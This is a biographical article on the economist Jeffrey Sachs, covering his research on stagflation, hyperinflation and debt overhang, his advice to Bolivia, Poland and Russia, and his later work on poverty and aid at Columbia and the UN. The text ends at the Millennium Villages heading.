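# Jeffrey Sachs's career: macroeconomics, economic reform, sustainable development and automation

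## Harvard: training, posts and early work on inflation and debt

Jeffrey Sachs (born 1954) is an American economist who made his name in the 1980s with research on inflation and foreign debt. He advised Bolivia, Poland and Russia on economic reform, and in 2002 he left Harvard for Columbia University to work on poverty and sustainable development. Most readers know him as an adviser to governments or an advocate of foreign aid. His smaller body of work on automation came later. From 2012 he published models in which smarter machines can leave later generations poorer, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a chapter in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 research volume. He wrote several of those models with Laurence Kotlikoff, with whom he and Leamer had built a simulation of international trade decades earlier.

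In the 1970s Sachs studied who loses when oil becomes expensive, and in the 1980s who loses when a country cannot pay its debts. In both cases he wanted to know whether dividing the loss differently would leave everyone better off. He later asked much the same question about automation.

### Education and posts

Sachs earned all his economics degrees at Harvard: a BA in 1976, an MA in 1978 and a PhD in 1980. His thesis adviser was Martin Feldstein, who later chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers. Harvard hired Sachs as an assistant professor in 1980 and made him an associate professor in 1982.

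Sachs became a full professor with tenure at Harvard in 1983, most likely at the age of 28. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2017) dates the professorship from 1984, but *Six Up, Six Down*, a spring 1984 article in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, includes him among the professors who were new the previous fall. The Harvard Gazette (2007) also gives 1983 but says he was a full professor "at the age of 29", which he did not reach until that November.

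Sachs later ran the Harvard Institute for International Development (July 1995 to June 1999), whose project in Russia ended in a lawsuit, and Harvard's Center for International Development (July 1998 to June 2002). Columbia then offered him a chair and the directorship of its Earth Institute. He told the Crimson that Columbia's closeness to the United Nations was a major reason for going (Maytal, *Sachs’ Departure A Blow To Harvard*). In the same article, Feldstein predicted that Sachs would not find students as good in New York.

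### Oil, wages and unemployment

Sachs's dissertation was about the costs of production in economies open to trade, and his first well-known research grew out of the same subject. In 1979 and 1980 he spent time in Jerusalem working with the Israeli economist Michael Bruno on stagflation, the combination of high inflation, slow growth and high unemployment that rich countries experienced after the oil price rise of 1973. The standard view was that unemployment came from too little spending, and that governments could cure it by spending more. In *Supply vs. Demand Approaches to the Problem of Stagflation*, Bruno and Sachs (1979) attributed much of stagflation to the supply side, meaning the cost of producing things.

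In a made-up example, a worker uses $10 of oil to produce goods worth $100 and earns $85, leaving the employer $5. If the price of oil doubles, only $80 is left for the worker and the employer together. If the wage falls to $78, the employer still makes $2 and keeps the job. If the wage stays at $85, the employer loses $5 on every such job and starts cutting them.

Whether more government spending helps depends on how wages respond to prices. Suppose it pushes all prices up by 10 percent. The goods now sell for $110 and the oil costs $22, which leaves $88. If the wage stays at $85, the job is profitable again. If unions or contracts raise wages in step with prices, the wage rises to $93.50, the job still loses money, and the country has inflation as well as unemployment. Economists call the first case a rigid nominal wage and the second a rigid real wage.

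Sachs thought Europe and Japan were closer to the second case and the United States to the first. In *Wages, Profits, and Macroeconomic Adjustment* (1979), he showed that real hourly pay grew quickly between 1969 and 1973 in the five largest industrial economies outside North America. After the shocks of 1972 to 1974, pay growth in those countries slowed only gradually, and profits absorbed much of the loss. Real wage growth in the United States slowed sharply. Sachs (1983) then developed a measure of the "wage gap", roughly the amount by which real wages exceed the level at which firms would employ everyone who wants work, and found it a useful guide to supply conditions outside the United States. Bruno and Sachs combined the theory and the country comparisons in *Economics of Worldwide Stagflation* (1985).

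Other economists took up the distinction between rigid real wages and rigid nominal wages. Branson and Rotemberg used the same general framework in *International adjustment with wage rigidity*. In their simplest model, expansion in a country with rigid real wages raises prices worldwide and increases output in the other country, where nominal wages are rigid. The result is less clear in a model with two goods.

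The evidence for the theory was suggestive but not conclusive. Bruno and Sachs used a simulation to argue that higher oil prices could account for a large part of the world recession, but a simulation can only show that the effect is big enough under its assumptions. Real wages were also not completely rigid everywhere. In *The Oil Crises*, Sovala tested the theory on Finland and found that real wages fell somewhat when materials became more expensive.

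### How printing money becomes hyperinflation

Hyperinflation is a rise in prices so fast that money stops working as a store of value. Economists usually use Phillip Cagan's 1956 threshold of 50 percent a month. At that rate, something that costs 100 pesos in January costs nearly 13,000 a year later. Bolivia passed the threshold in 1984 and became Sachs's main case. He wrote about it first in *The Bolivian Hyperinflation and Stabilization* and then in more detail, with the economist Juan Antonio Morales, in *The Emergence of Hyperinflation, 1982-85* (1990).

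Bolivia had covered its budget deficits in the 1970s by borrowing abroad. In 1980, new foreign loans to the public sector still exceeded interest payments by 6.2 percent of national income. Then the lenders stopped, and by 1983 interest payments exceeded new loans by 4.6 percent of national income. The government did not raise taxes or cut spending enough to make up the difference, so the central bank created the missing money.

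When a government prints money to buy goods, prices rise and everyone who holds cash loses value. Economists call this the inflation tax, or seigniorage. Suppose the public holds cash that would buy 100 units of goods, and the government needs to raise 10 units a month by printing money. It has to expand the money supply by about 10 percent a month, and prices rise with it. As cash loses value, people hold less of it, perhaps 50 units' worth. Raising the same 10 units now requires expanding the money supply by 20 percent a month. Once people hold only 20 units' worth, it requires 50 percent, and the country is in hyperinflation although the government still raises only 10 units a month.

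The inflation tax also has a ceiling. In Cagan's model, people's cash holdings shrink exponentially as they come to expect more inflation. If π is the inflation rate and *b* measures how sensitive cash holdings are to expected inflation, the tax's steady yield is proportional to π·e^(−*b*π), which peaks at π = 1/*b*. A government that needs more than the peak can get it only by keeping inflation ahead of what people expect. As expectations catch up, the government prints money faster, and inflation climbs without limit. The Bolivian figures fit this model. From 1982 to mid-1985, money creation brought in about 12 percent of national income a year, with no upward trend, while high inflation turned into hyperinflation.

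Meanwhile ordinary taxes collapse, mostly because of the delay between earning income and paying tax on it. With prices rising 50 percent a month, a tax bill paid three months late is worth about 30 percent of its original value. Morales and Sachs traced several other leaks:

- Many sales taxes were fixed sums in pesos, and officials raised them late or never.
- The official exchange rate lagged far behind the black market, so traders smuggled goods past the customs office. Peru, which had no tin mines, became a tin exporter.
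- The state oil company had to sell fuel at home for as little as a seventh of the world price, and paid little tax as a result.

Bolivia's central government revenue fell from about 9 percent of national income in 1981 to 1.3 percent in 1985. By then the country had almost stopped making the foreign debt payments that originally caused the inflation, but its ruined tax system kept the inflation going.

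A stabilization programme is a package of budget, money and exchange-rate measures meant to stop hyperinflation. Economists disagreed about why such programmes can work within days. Thomas Sargent had argued in a study of earlier hyperinflations that prices stop rising when the public becomes convinced that the government has permanently changed its policies. Sachs had a simpler explanation. By 1985 Bolivians were already saving and setting prices in dollars, and used pesos mainly for payments. If the government could hold the peso steady against the dollar, peso prices would stop rising at once, whether or not people trusted the government.

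Sachs had two pieces of evidence that confidence came late. Interest rates on peso loans stayed at 5 percent a month or more until October 1986, long after prices had settled, which suggests that lenders still expected the peso to fall. And the public's real cash holdings, which had dropped from 10.3 billion pesos (at 1980 prices) in 1983 to 3.0 billion on the eve of the programme, had recovered only to 3.6 billion by June 1986. This evidence is decent, though people who have learned to save in dollars may be slow to go back even to a currency they trust. Sachs agreed with Sargent that in the longer run a government can't hold its exchange rate without closing the deficit. He also limited his claim to hyperinflation, because in countries where inflation is high but less extreme, many contracts are still in local money and a fixed exchange rate alone won't stop prices from rising.

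### Debt overhang and the case for forgiveness

Bolivia's trouble had begun with foreign loans, and more than forty countries fell into debt crisis in the early 1980s. Sachs (1987), in *International Policy Coordination*, traced the cause to a reversal in interest rates and export growth that hardly anyone, including academics, had foreseen. In 1979 interest on dollar loans averaged 11.2 percent, while the export earnings of developing countries that did not sell fuel grew by 27.1 percent. A country in that position can borrow all the interest it owes and its debt will still shrink relative to its exports. By 1982 interest was 14.4 percent and export earnings were falling by 5.2 percent. Sachs also held the borrowers partly responsible, since Mexico fell into crisis even though its export earnings had nearly quadrupled in four years.

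He was more critical of how rich countries handled the crisis, arguing that their governments cared more about repayment to their own banks than about growth in the debtor countries. He thought this priority was reasonable at first, because at the end of 1982 the nine largest American banks had lent developing countries nearly three times their own capital, and a wave of defaults could have bankrupted them. By 1987 that danger had receded, but the debtors were still not growing.

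His alternative rests on debt overhang, a debt so large that the gains from reform would go to the creditors, which leaves the debtor little reason to reform. Sachs (1989), in *Conditionality, Debt Relief, and the Developing Country Debt Crisis*, gave a numerical example. A country owes $150 million and will be able to pay $100 million. If it gave up $10 million of consumption now and invested the money in export industries, it could pay $120 million. But the creditors would receive all of the extra $20 million, so the country does not invest. If the creditors forgave $45 million, the country would owe $105 million and could keep $15 million of the extra $20 million. It would then gain by investing, and the creditors would receive $105 million instead of $100 million.

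| | Debt stays at $150m | Debt cut to $105m |
|---|---|---|
| Country invests | nothing | $10m |
| Future capacity to pay | $100m | $120m |
| Creditors receive | $100m | $105m |
| Country keeps | nothing | $15m |

The creditors gain $5 million. The country gives up $10 million now for $15 million later, which is worthwhile even if its government discounts the future at 30 percent.

A more impatient government, one that discounts the future at 60 percent, would still refuse. Sachs therefore added a $5 million loan from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in payments crises on condition that they change their policies. With the loan, the country initially gives up only $5 million, later repays the IMF $5.5 million and keeps $9.5 million, so it accepts. Neither forgiveness nor the loan would be enough alone.

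Sachs's early work shows two habits that continued through his later career. The first was to go straight from a small model to a plan that a finance minister could sign. He knew that ministers often sign agreements they lack the authority to carry out. By one count he cited, 24 of 30 programmes under one of the IMF's lending schemes had broken down, lapsed or needed renegotiation, though these failures had many possible causes and it is impossible to tell from the count how many were due to debt. The second habit was to ask rich creditors or donors to bear part of the cost. He could argue to the banks that debt forgiveness would pay for itself, but when he later appealed for aid to poor countries, he could not promise donors their money back.

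Paul Krugman, another leading trade economist, credited Sachs with showing how an overhang distorts a debtor's incentives. But in *Financing vs. Forgiving a Debt Overhang*, Krugman (1988) argued that creditors who keep their full claim hold an option, because they can collect if the country has a stroke of luck. In Sachs's example, if there is even a one-in-ten chance of a windfall that lets the country pay the full $150 million, keeping the full claim yields $105 million on average, and the creditors gain nothing from forgiveness. Krugman suggested tying payments to things the debtor can't influence, such as oil prices. *LDC Debt* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1988) compared several ways of doing so.

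Early tests of how much a debt overhang depresses investment gave mixed results. *Debt Overhang, Debt Reduction and Investment* (1990), an IMF study of the Philippines, supported Sachs. It estimated that a $1.3 billion debt reduction would raise investment demand by between 0.5% and 2% of national income, a wide range from a single country. A broader critique, *Debt overhang, liquidity constraints and adjustment incentives*, found the theory ambiguous and the evidence for it weak, and concluded that new loans would raise the average debtor's investment more than forgiveness would. On that view, the countries had stopped investing because they had run out of cash, whatever their incentives. International policy nevertheless moved toward Sachs's position in 1989, when the strategy shifted from lending more to reducing what the debtors owed.

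## Advising Bolivia, Poland and Russia, 1985 to 1994

Between 1985 and 1994 Sachs gave three governments much the same advice: free prices at once, close the budget deficit, make the currency convertible and get foreigners to bear part of the cost. Bolivia and Poland stopped extreme inflation within months, but Russia did not. Economists still disagree about whether the advice was wrong for Russia or Russia never followed it.

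### Bolivia

Hugo Banzer, a general who had ruled Bolivia from 1971 to 1978, was running for president in 1985 when he sought Sachs's help with a plan against inflation. In *What I did in Russia*, Sachs (2012) recalls that former students invited him that July. Banzer lost to Víctor Paz Estenssoro, who took office in early August and announced his programme, Supreme Decree 21060, on August 29. Sachs became an adviser to the new government later that year, so he probably influenced the decree but did not write it. Lipton and Sachs (1990) credited the planning minister, Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada, with managing the reforms. Sánchez de Lozada used to say that anyone cutting off a cat's tail should do it in one stroke.

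Published figures for the peak of Bolivia's inflation differ because they cover different periods. According to Sachs, prices rose by 20,000 percent in the twelve months to August 1985, or about 56 percent a month. Between May and August 1985 they rose at an annualized rate of 60,000 percent, or about 70 percent a month. Morales (1987), in *Inflation Stabilization in Bolivia*, averaged all seventeen months of hyperinflation and got 46 percent a month.

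In the short run, the decree's most important measure was raising the price of fuel from about 3 cents a litre to the world price of 28 cents. The state oil company could pay substantial taxes again, which gave the government new revenue within days. Morales and Sachs (1990), in *Ending the Hyperinflation, 1985-88*, calculated that the fuel price and the company's renewed taxes on exports brought in about 7 percent of national income. Central government revenue rose from 1.3 percent of national income in the first nine months of 1985 to 10.3 percent in the last three. The government also froze public wages, stopped almost all public investment and continued to pay foreign banks nothing. It no longer needed the central bank to print money.

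The government let the peso fall from the official rate of 67,000 per dollar to the black-market rate of about 1.1 million, and kept it there. It also lifted almost all price controls and let firms hire and fire freely. It did so much at once partly because the state was barely functioning. Officials who no longer had to police thousands of prices could concentrate on collecting taxes.

In the four weeks to September 1, prices rose about 64 percent. They rose another 37 percent the following week because of the new fuel price and exchange rate, then fell about 7 percent over the next four weeks. Inflation returned briefly around the new year, after the central bank issued too much money, but from late January to early November 1986 prices rose only 9 percent in total.

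The government declared a state of siege, a constitutional emergency measure, to break a general strike against the programme. Sachs leaves this out when he writes that the changes happened peacefully and under constitutional rule. The price of tin then fell by 60 percent in October 1985, and the state mining company dismissed more than 20,000 miners, most of its workforce. The programme called for cuts in state employment, but cheap tin would have closed many of the mines anyway, so it is hard to say how many of the dismissals the programme caused.

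National output fell by 2.9 percent in 1986 and grew by an estimated 2.3 percent in 1987 and 3.0 percent in 1988. Morales and Sachs concluded that stabilization had caused at most a brief contraction, because output had been shrinking at the same average rate since 1981 and Bolivia had just lost export earnings worth about 10 percent of national income. This argument is reasonable for total output, but it does not address the harm to miners. Sachs concedes that growth afterwards remained very modest.

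Most of the outside help came after inflation had stopped. The IMF agreed to lend in June 1986, although Bolivia was still not making payments on its bank debt. The World Bank supported an Emergency Social Fund, which Sachs helped to design, to pay for schools, clinics and other local projects. In 1988 the banks agreed to let Bolivia buy back debt at 11 cents on the dollar, in line with Sachs's argument that creditors should write off debts too large to collect.

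### Poland

In January 1989, Poland's communist government asked Sachs for advice on its foreign debt. He refused to come while Solidarity, the opposition movement that had begun as a trade union, was illegal. He arrived in April, on the day it became legal again. Output was no higher than in 1978, shops were short of almost everything, and by the end of 1989 the country owed foreigners $40.3 billion. Inflation was already high when the government freed most food prices in August, under an agreement that tied wages to prices. Prices rose by 636 percent over the whole of 1989.

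That summer Sachs and the economist David Lipton wrote a plan at the request of Jacek Kuroń, a Solidarity leader. *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* (Lipton and Sachs, 1989) proposed abolishing price controls and nearly all subsidies immediately, fixing a single exchange rate and suspending interest payments to foreign banks. They called this a "shock" approach, a word Sachs later came to dislike. They also promised that living standards would probably hold steady or rise from the start, partly because the government would spend half to three quarters of the savings from cutting subsidies on higher wages.

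Loungani (2012), in the IMF magazine profile *A Project in Every Port*, is somewhat too generous in crediting Sachs with drafting the Polish government's blueprint. Sachs and Lipton wrote their plan before Solidarity came to power in September 1989, and by Sachs's account Leszek Balcerowicz, who led the reforms, already had his own outlines when they met him that month. They then worked closely with his team. The final programme was also harder on workers than their summer plan. Sachs and Lipton had wanted to abolish a tax on large wage increases, but Balcerowicz's programme let state firms raise their total wages by only 30 percent of the increase in prices in January 1990 and 20 percent after that, and taxed anything above the limit at 200 percent or more.

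The programme started on January 1, 1990. The government freed about 95 percent of prices, cut subsidies and raised regulated coal and electricity prices by 300 to 600 percent. The central bank charged commercial banks 36 percent interest for January alone. The government also devalued the zloty to 9,500 to the dollar and made it convertible for importers, who could buy as many dollars as they wanted at that rate. The fixed rate was meant to hold down the prices of traded goods, and imports were meant to compete with state monopolies that the government had not had time to break up.

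| | Monthly inflation (%) | Zlotys per dollar, official rate | Black-market rate as a multiple of the official rate | Real wage (January 1989 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1989 | 54.8 | 1,970 | 4.1 | 1.06 |
| November 1989 | 22.4 | 3,077 | 2.2 | 1.08 |
| December 1989 | 17.7 | 5,235 | 1.7 | 1.36 |
| January 1990 | 78.6 | 9,500 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| February 1990 | 23.9 | 9,500 | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| March 1990 | 4.7 | 9,500 | 1.0 | 0.69 |

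These figures come from Lipton and Sachs. The February number is misleading because it compares average prices in January and February, and most of the January increase came in the first two weeks. Prices rose by about 5 percent from the end of January to the end of February.

Poland's reserves covered only about a month of imports from the West, so few people would have believed it could hold the exchange rate alone. Western governments provided a $1 billion stabilization fund, which Sachs had lobbied for in Washington, and the IMF agreed to lend $700 million. Interest due in 1990 would have taken more than 40 percent of Poland's earnings from exports to the West, but in February the governments to which it owed most of its debt postponed nearly all the payments due to them until after March 1991. By 1991 Poland had won a 50 percent reduction of its debts.

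Queues almost disappeared within weeks. But industrial sales in the first quarter of 1990 were about 30 percent lower than a year earlier, and official figures show that national output fell by 11 percent in 1990 and 7 percent in 1991. Sachs argues that the real decline was smaller, because statisticians missed many new private businesses. He and Lipton also argued that the fall in real wages overstated people's losses, because in 1989 they had often found nothing to buy with their pay. Opinion polls offer some support for this view. The share of Poles who described their material situation as at least "not bad" rose from 13 percent in September 1989 to 27 percent in March 1990, though most still described it as bad.

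In spring 1990 they thought unemployment might temporarily reach 10 percent, but by the end of 1993 it was about 16 percent. Inflation also stayed high after the emergency was over, with prices rising by about 60 percent during 1991. Still, the economy was growing by 1992 and was among the fastest-growing in Europe by the middle of the decade. Poland achieved this without quickly privatizing its large state firms. Sachs had supported investment funds that would own shares in them, but the funds played only a small part, and he now thinks that was probably for the best.

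### Russia

Poland's results drew reformers in Moscow to Sachs's advice. He thought their task would be much harder than Poland's. Oil production was falling, foreign debts were coming due, and many Soviet factories used up materials worth more than the goods they made. In 1991 he estimated that the Soviet Union would need about $30 billion a year in grants and cheap loans for five years. In December he told President Boris Yeltsin that Russia alone would need about $15 billion a year, a $5 billion stabilization fund and deep debt relief.

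Yegor Gaidar, who led Yeltsin's economic team, freed most prices on January 2, 1992. Central planning had already broken down, and Gaidar feared that farmers would stop sending food to the cities if prices stayed fixed. Goods returned to the shops within weeks, as in Poland, but inflation did not stop. According to the American newsletter Racket News, it exceeded 2,500 percent in 1992. Officially recorded output fell by roughly 40 percent between 1990 and 1998.

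Sachs blames the inflation on money creation, which he traces to the common currency and to Viktor Gerashchenko. Fifteen newly independent countries still used the ruble, and each had a central bank that could issue ruble credits. A country that did so got the full benefit of the spending but shared the resulting inflation with the other fourteen, so all of them had reason to issue too much. Sachs wanted separate currencies and says the IMF delayed them by more than a year. Gerashchenko took over Russia's central bank in mid-1992 with the parliament's backing. Sachs says Gerashchenko planned to get factories working again by increasing the money supply by around 30 percent a month, a rate at which it would grow 23-fold in a year.

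Sachs says that little of his advice was followed after the first days of 1992. Gaidar lost his job in December, and Sachs stayed on only because the new finance minister, Boris Fedorov, asked him to. Sachs and Anders Åslund, a Swedish economist who also advised the government, resigned in January 1994 after reformers did badly in parliamentary elections. Within days Sachs published articles titled *What a menacing mess we've made* and *Betrayal*.

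### The dispute over shock therapy

Sachs says that critics confuse two meanings of "shock therapy". One is rapidly removing price controls in a country with severe shortages, which he recommended. The other is removing government from the economy in general, which he says he never favored. The record mostly supports him, since his 1989 plan for Poland kept some large firms in public hands and strengthened workers' councils. In a later essay, *How the Neocons Chose Hegemony Over Peace*, he again writes that he had always wanted a mixed economy on social democratic lines.

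The anthropologist Janine Wedel makes a different criticism, that a small group of Americans and Russians took control of Western economic aid to Russia, often acting for several parties at once. Sachs, Aslund and colleagues (2000) argued with her and her supporters in *Tainted Transactions*, published in The National Interest, an American foreign policy journal. Sachs wrote that he received only his academic salary and never invested in Russia. Wedel replied that she had not accused him of investing, but that a project billed to his company, Jeffrey D. Sachs and Associates, had paid him $322,728 in salary and fees. The two may be describing some of the same money, because the UN University institute in Helsinki, which Sachs says covered his leave from Harvard, sponsored the project.

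Wedel's more damaging evidence concerns privatization. Sachs says he had only a tangential role in it. He says he favoured vouchers for small and medium-sized firms, wanted to delay the sale of the largest, and objected to giving managers more than 5 percent of the shares. But Wedel quoted documents in which Sachs's company told the Finnish government that his team had helped design the law on mass privatization. This counts against his account, although advisers reporting to a funder have good reason to exaggerate their influence. Sachs had left his post before the most notorious transfers, the "loans for shares" deals of 1995, in which well-connected banks obtained oil and other natural resource companies very cheaply. He says he warned Western officials about them at the time.

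In the same exchange Åslund argued that Russia had suffered from too little reform, noting that Poland and Estonia had reformed more thoroughly and done better. Peter Reddaway, a political scientist, objected that it was naive to complain that Yeltsin lacked the will, because any Russian government that applied the full programme would have fallen. Both descriptions are only partly right, because Russia freed prices and privatized quickly but was slow to control its money supply, whereas Poland did so quickly but was slow to privatize. Russia's inflation is therefore poor evidence against the monetary policy Sachs recommended, and Poland's recovery is poor evidence for rapid privatization.

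### Privatization and death rates

Life expectancy for Russian men fell from 64 years in 1990 to 57 in 1994. Stuckler, King and McKee (2009), in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, asked whether privatization could explain why death rates rose much more in some post-communist countries than in others. They studied men aged 15 to 59 in 25 countries (Medical Xpress, 2009) between 1989 and 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it privatized at least a quarter of its large state firms within two years through vouchers and giveaways to insiders.

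After controlling for price and trade liberalization, income and other differences, they found that mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in male death rates (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7). They suggested unemployment as one cause. The association was no longer statistically significant where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organization such as a church or a union.

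In *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, Earle and Gehlbach (2010) tried to reproduce the result. They noted that it came entirely from the former Soviet Union, and made three changes to the analysis there. They recoded one of the privatization measures to match its published definition, allowed a year or two for the policy to affect deaths, and accounted for each country's long-term trend. Any one change weakened the link substantially, and any two removed it. In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, they also found no effect when they compared regions within Russia, and little sign that privatization had raised unemployment. In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) also rejected the finding, using the original data.

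The result is weak evidence because it vanishes after two reasonable changes, but that doesn't show that privatization was harmless. King, McKee and others later started a project to collect better data. In its published plan, *Mortality in Transition*, Irdam, King and colleagues (2016) acknowledged that earlier studies could not examine social and individual causes of death together. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017) then compared Russian towns that each depended on a single industry, and found higher death rates among working-age men where privatization had been fast. Whether fast privatization raised death rates is still an open question, and it has limited bearing on Sachs because the 2009 study treated price liberalization, the policy he is best known for, as a control variable.

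### The lawsuit over Harvard's Russia project

Sachs took over the Harvard Institute for International Development a year and a half after he stopped advising Russia. One of the institute's roughly sixty projects used American aid money to advise the Russian government on privatization. The Harvard economist Andrei Shleifer directed the project, and the lawyer Jonathan Hay ran its Moscow office. Shleifer was also investing in Russian securities, which broke the project's conflict-of-interest rules.

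The US government sued Harvard, Shleifer and Hay in 2000. A federal judge found in 2004 that Harvard had broken its contract and that the two men were liable for fraud. The defendants settled in 2005, and Harvard agreed to pay $26.5 million and Shleifer $2 million, without admitting wrongdoing.

The government did not sue Sachs. He says that Shleifer hid the investments from him, and that he and the US aid agency closed the project as soon as they learned of the problem in spring 1997. Wedel pointed out that Sachs and Shleifer had earlier been senior members of the Russia project run by Sachs's company, but she also described them as rivals who later ran largely separate operations. Shleifer and Hay committed the misconduct, but Sachs ran the institute for nearly two years while its controls failed to catch it, and he bears some responsibility for that.

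### Would more aid have saved the Russian reforms?

Sachs has long argued that Western aid was essential in Russia and that its absence helps explain why the country did worse than Poland. Poland's creditors postponed its debt payments within weeks of the start of its programme. In November 1991, however, the rich countries' negotiators warned Gaidar that they would stop emergency food aid if Russia suspended payments, and Russia kept paying until it ran out of cash in February 1992. Western governments announced a $24 billion package that April, but much of it consisted of loans for buying their own exports, and the stabilization fund it promised never came into operation. The fund Sachs had proposed for Russia, at about $34 per inhabitant, was not extravagant compared with Poland's, which was worth about $26.

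But Bolivia is a problem for his argument, because it ended its hyperinflation in September 1985, nine months before the IMF agreed to lend. Bolivia did save money by not paying its banks, but so did Russia once it had run out of cash. The important difference was that Bolivia had closed its budget deficit and stopped printing money. Poland had done the same, and its budget was apparently in surplus in the first quarter of 1990. If Russia had promised to sell dollars at a fixed rate while its central bank kept expanding the money supply, people would have exchanged their new rubles for dollars until the fund was empty.

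Sachs's better argument is that visible help in early 1992 would have built political support for the reforms and paid for pensions and health care while people adjusted. Gaidar had lost control of his economic team by April and of the central bank by June, so the help would have had to come almost at once. It might have kept him in office longer and preserved some chance of controlling the central bank. But Sachs himself lists other reasons why reform was easier in Poland, including a less hostile bureaucracy and a broad national agreement on the "return to Europe". Russia had no such agreement, and $15 billion a year might not have created one.

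## Columbia and the United Nations: poverty and sustainable development

Sachs had wanted foreign money to help Russia's government through a crisis. At Columbia, from 2002, he argued for much larger sums for countries that had been poor for generations. His main concern was tropical Africa, where income per person had fallen by about 1 percent a year between 1980 and 2000. He argued that a large but temporary increase in aid would start growth that could then continue without help.

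### The poverty trap

In *Ending Africa's Poverty Trap*, Sachs, McArthur and colleagues (2004) questioned the view of many economists that bad government was to blame for poverty in tropical Africa. They studied 33 countries in the region with an average income of 74 cents a day. Eight were well governed for their level of income, by World Bank measures, but household consumption per person was lower in 2000 than in 1980 in five of them. The tropical African countries also grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than other developing countries with similar starting incomes and governance.

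Their explanation was a poverty trap, in which people are too poor to save and invest, and so stay poor without outside help. A country's roads, tools and power lines wear out, and as its population grows, more people have to share them. The country must therefore save a certain amount every year just to keep its capital per person from shrinking. Very poor households cannot save that much because they spend nearly everything on food, fuel and shelter.

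In a made-up example, basic needs cost $300 a year, each $100 of capital produces $50 a year, and people save 20 percent of what they earn above $300. To keep up with wear and population growth, they need to save an amount equal to 5 percent of their capital each year.

| Capital per person | Income | Saving | Saving needed to keep up | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 | $40 | $50 | −$10 |
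| $1,100 | $550 | $50 | $55 | −$5 |
| $1,200 | $600 | $60 | $60 | 0 |
| $1,400 | $700 | $80 | $70 | +$10 |

A country with $1,000 of capital per person, below the threshold of $1,200, gets poorer every year. If donors add $100 per person, it still slides back, but if they add $400, it passes the threshold and keeps growing after they leave. This is why Sachs wanted a "big push" and could describe it as temporary.

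In general, let *k* be capital per person, *m* the capital per person that produces just enough for basic needs, *A* the output from each unit of capital, *s* the share of income above basic needs that people save, *n* population growth and *d* the rate at which capital wears out. When *k* is above *m*, it changes by *sA*(*k* − *m*) − (*n* + *d*)*k* each year. It grows only if it exceeds *sAm*/(*sA* − *n* − *d*), which is $1,200 in the example.

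Two other mechanisms can strengthen the trap. A little capital may produce almost nothing until a country has electricity, a working port and workers who can read. The poorest families also have the most children, partly because many children die young and parents depend on the survivors in old age. Private investors do not supply the missing capital, because the same bad roads and poor health keep them away.

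Sachs and colleagues thought geography made Africa especially vulnerable. Only a quarter of the people in an average tropical African country lived within 100 kilometres of the coast, compared with two thirds in other developing countries, so transport was expensive. Farmers irrigated 0.5 percent of their land, compared with 10.6 percent elsewhere. Malaria was harder to control than it had been in southern Europe or the United States, because Africa's malaria mosquitoes bite humans almost exclusively. The slave trade, colonial rule and neglect by rich countries had made Africa's situation worse.

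The growth comparison is good evidence that governance is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that low saving explains the rest. Distance from the sea can keep a country poor even if there is no threshold to cross. In that case aid would raise incomes, but they would fall back once it ended.

Sachs took the argument to a wide audience in *The End of Poverty* (2005). Kurlantzick (2006) summarized it as a claim that roughly $150 billion a year in aid could eliminate extreme poverty by 2025. Rich countries had repeatedly endorsed a target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in aid, but in 2002 they gave 0.23 percent, about $120 billion short of the target. As a group they have never reached it, and extreme poverty was not eliminated by 2025.

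### The argument with William Easterly

William Easterly, an economist at New York University who had spent years at the World Bank, became Sachs's best-known critic. He reviewed the book for the Washington Post. His main objection, in the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Easterly on Sachs* (2005), is that nobody understands the causes of poverty well enough to fix them all at once, and that large programmes run by outsiders often have unintended effects. In *The Big Push Déjà Vu*, Easterly (2006) argued that Sachs had always, since Bolivia, recommended doing everything quickly and with a great deal of Western money.

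Economists had first proposed big pushes in the 1950s. Easterly (2006), in *Reliving the 50s*, tested the idea against the growth records of poor countries and found little support for it. He preferred that each aid agency take on one task and answer for the result. Easterly (2007) used bed nets as an example. He expected trial and error to show how to get nets to the people who need them and how to persuade those people to sleep under them.

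In *Letters*, Sachs replied that Easterly had watched World Bank programmes fail and wrongly concluded that every bold effort would fail. Marginal Revolution's *Sachs v. Easterly* (2005) reproduces a passage in which Sachs estimated that controlling malaria in Africa would cost $3 a year for each person in the rich world. In a letter that Mankiw (2006) posted, Sachs also denied being a central planner.

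The $3 figure is a good answer to anyone who thinks malaria control is unaffordable, but it does not address Easterly's doubt about who will make sure the nets arrive. Sachs and Easterly needed evidence from a programme that had tried the whole package.

### Commissions, funds and advisory posts

Sachs had begun acting on the argument before the book came out, as chair of the World Health Organization's Commission on Macroeconomics and Health in 2000 and 2001. The commission's economists and health experts argued that disease causes poverty as well as resulting from it. They estimated that more spending on basic health care, much of it from donors, could save about 8 million lives a year by 2010.

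In the same period Sachs worked with Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, on the design of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which started work in 2002. Countries submit their own plans for funding, independent experts review them, and later payments depend on results. This meets part of Easterly's demand for accountability, although the Fund raises money on the scale that Sachs wanted. Many governments and campaigners helped to create the Fund, so it is hard to say how far Sachs was responsible for it.

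From 2002 to 2006 Sachs directed the UN Millennium Project, which Annan set up to work out how countries could meet the eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) on poverty, schooling, health and related problems by 2015. The project called on rich countries to double their aid, according to Probe International (2005). Its researchers estimated that poor countries would need to invest $101 to $127 per person a year, of which donors would pay $58 to $80 in the poorest places.

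Sachs worked from Columbia's Earth Institute, which he directed from 2002 to 2016. It brought together climate scientists, engineers, doctors and economists, and its staff led the village project that followed. Between 2002 and 2018, he was also a special adviser to UN Secretaries-General Annan, Ban Ki-moon and António Guterres. The post gave him access to heads of government but no aid budget.

### The Millennium Villages

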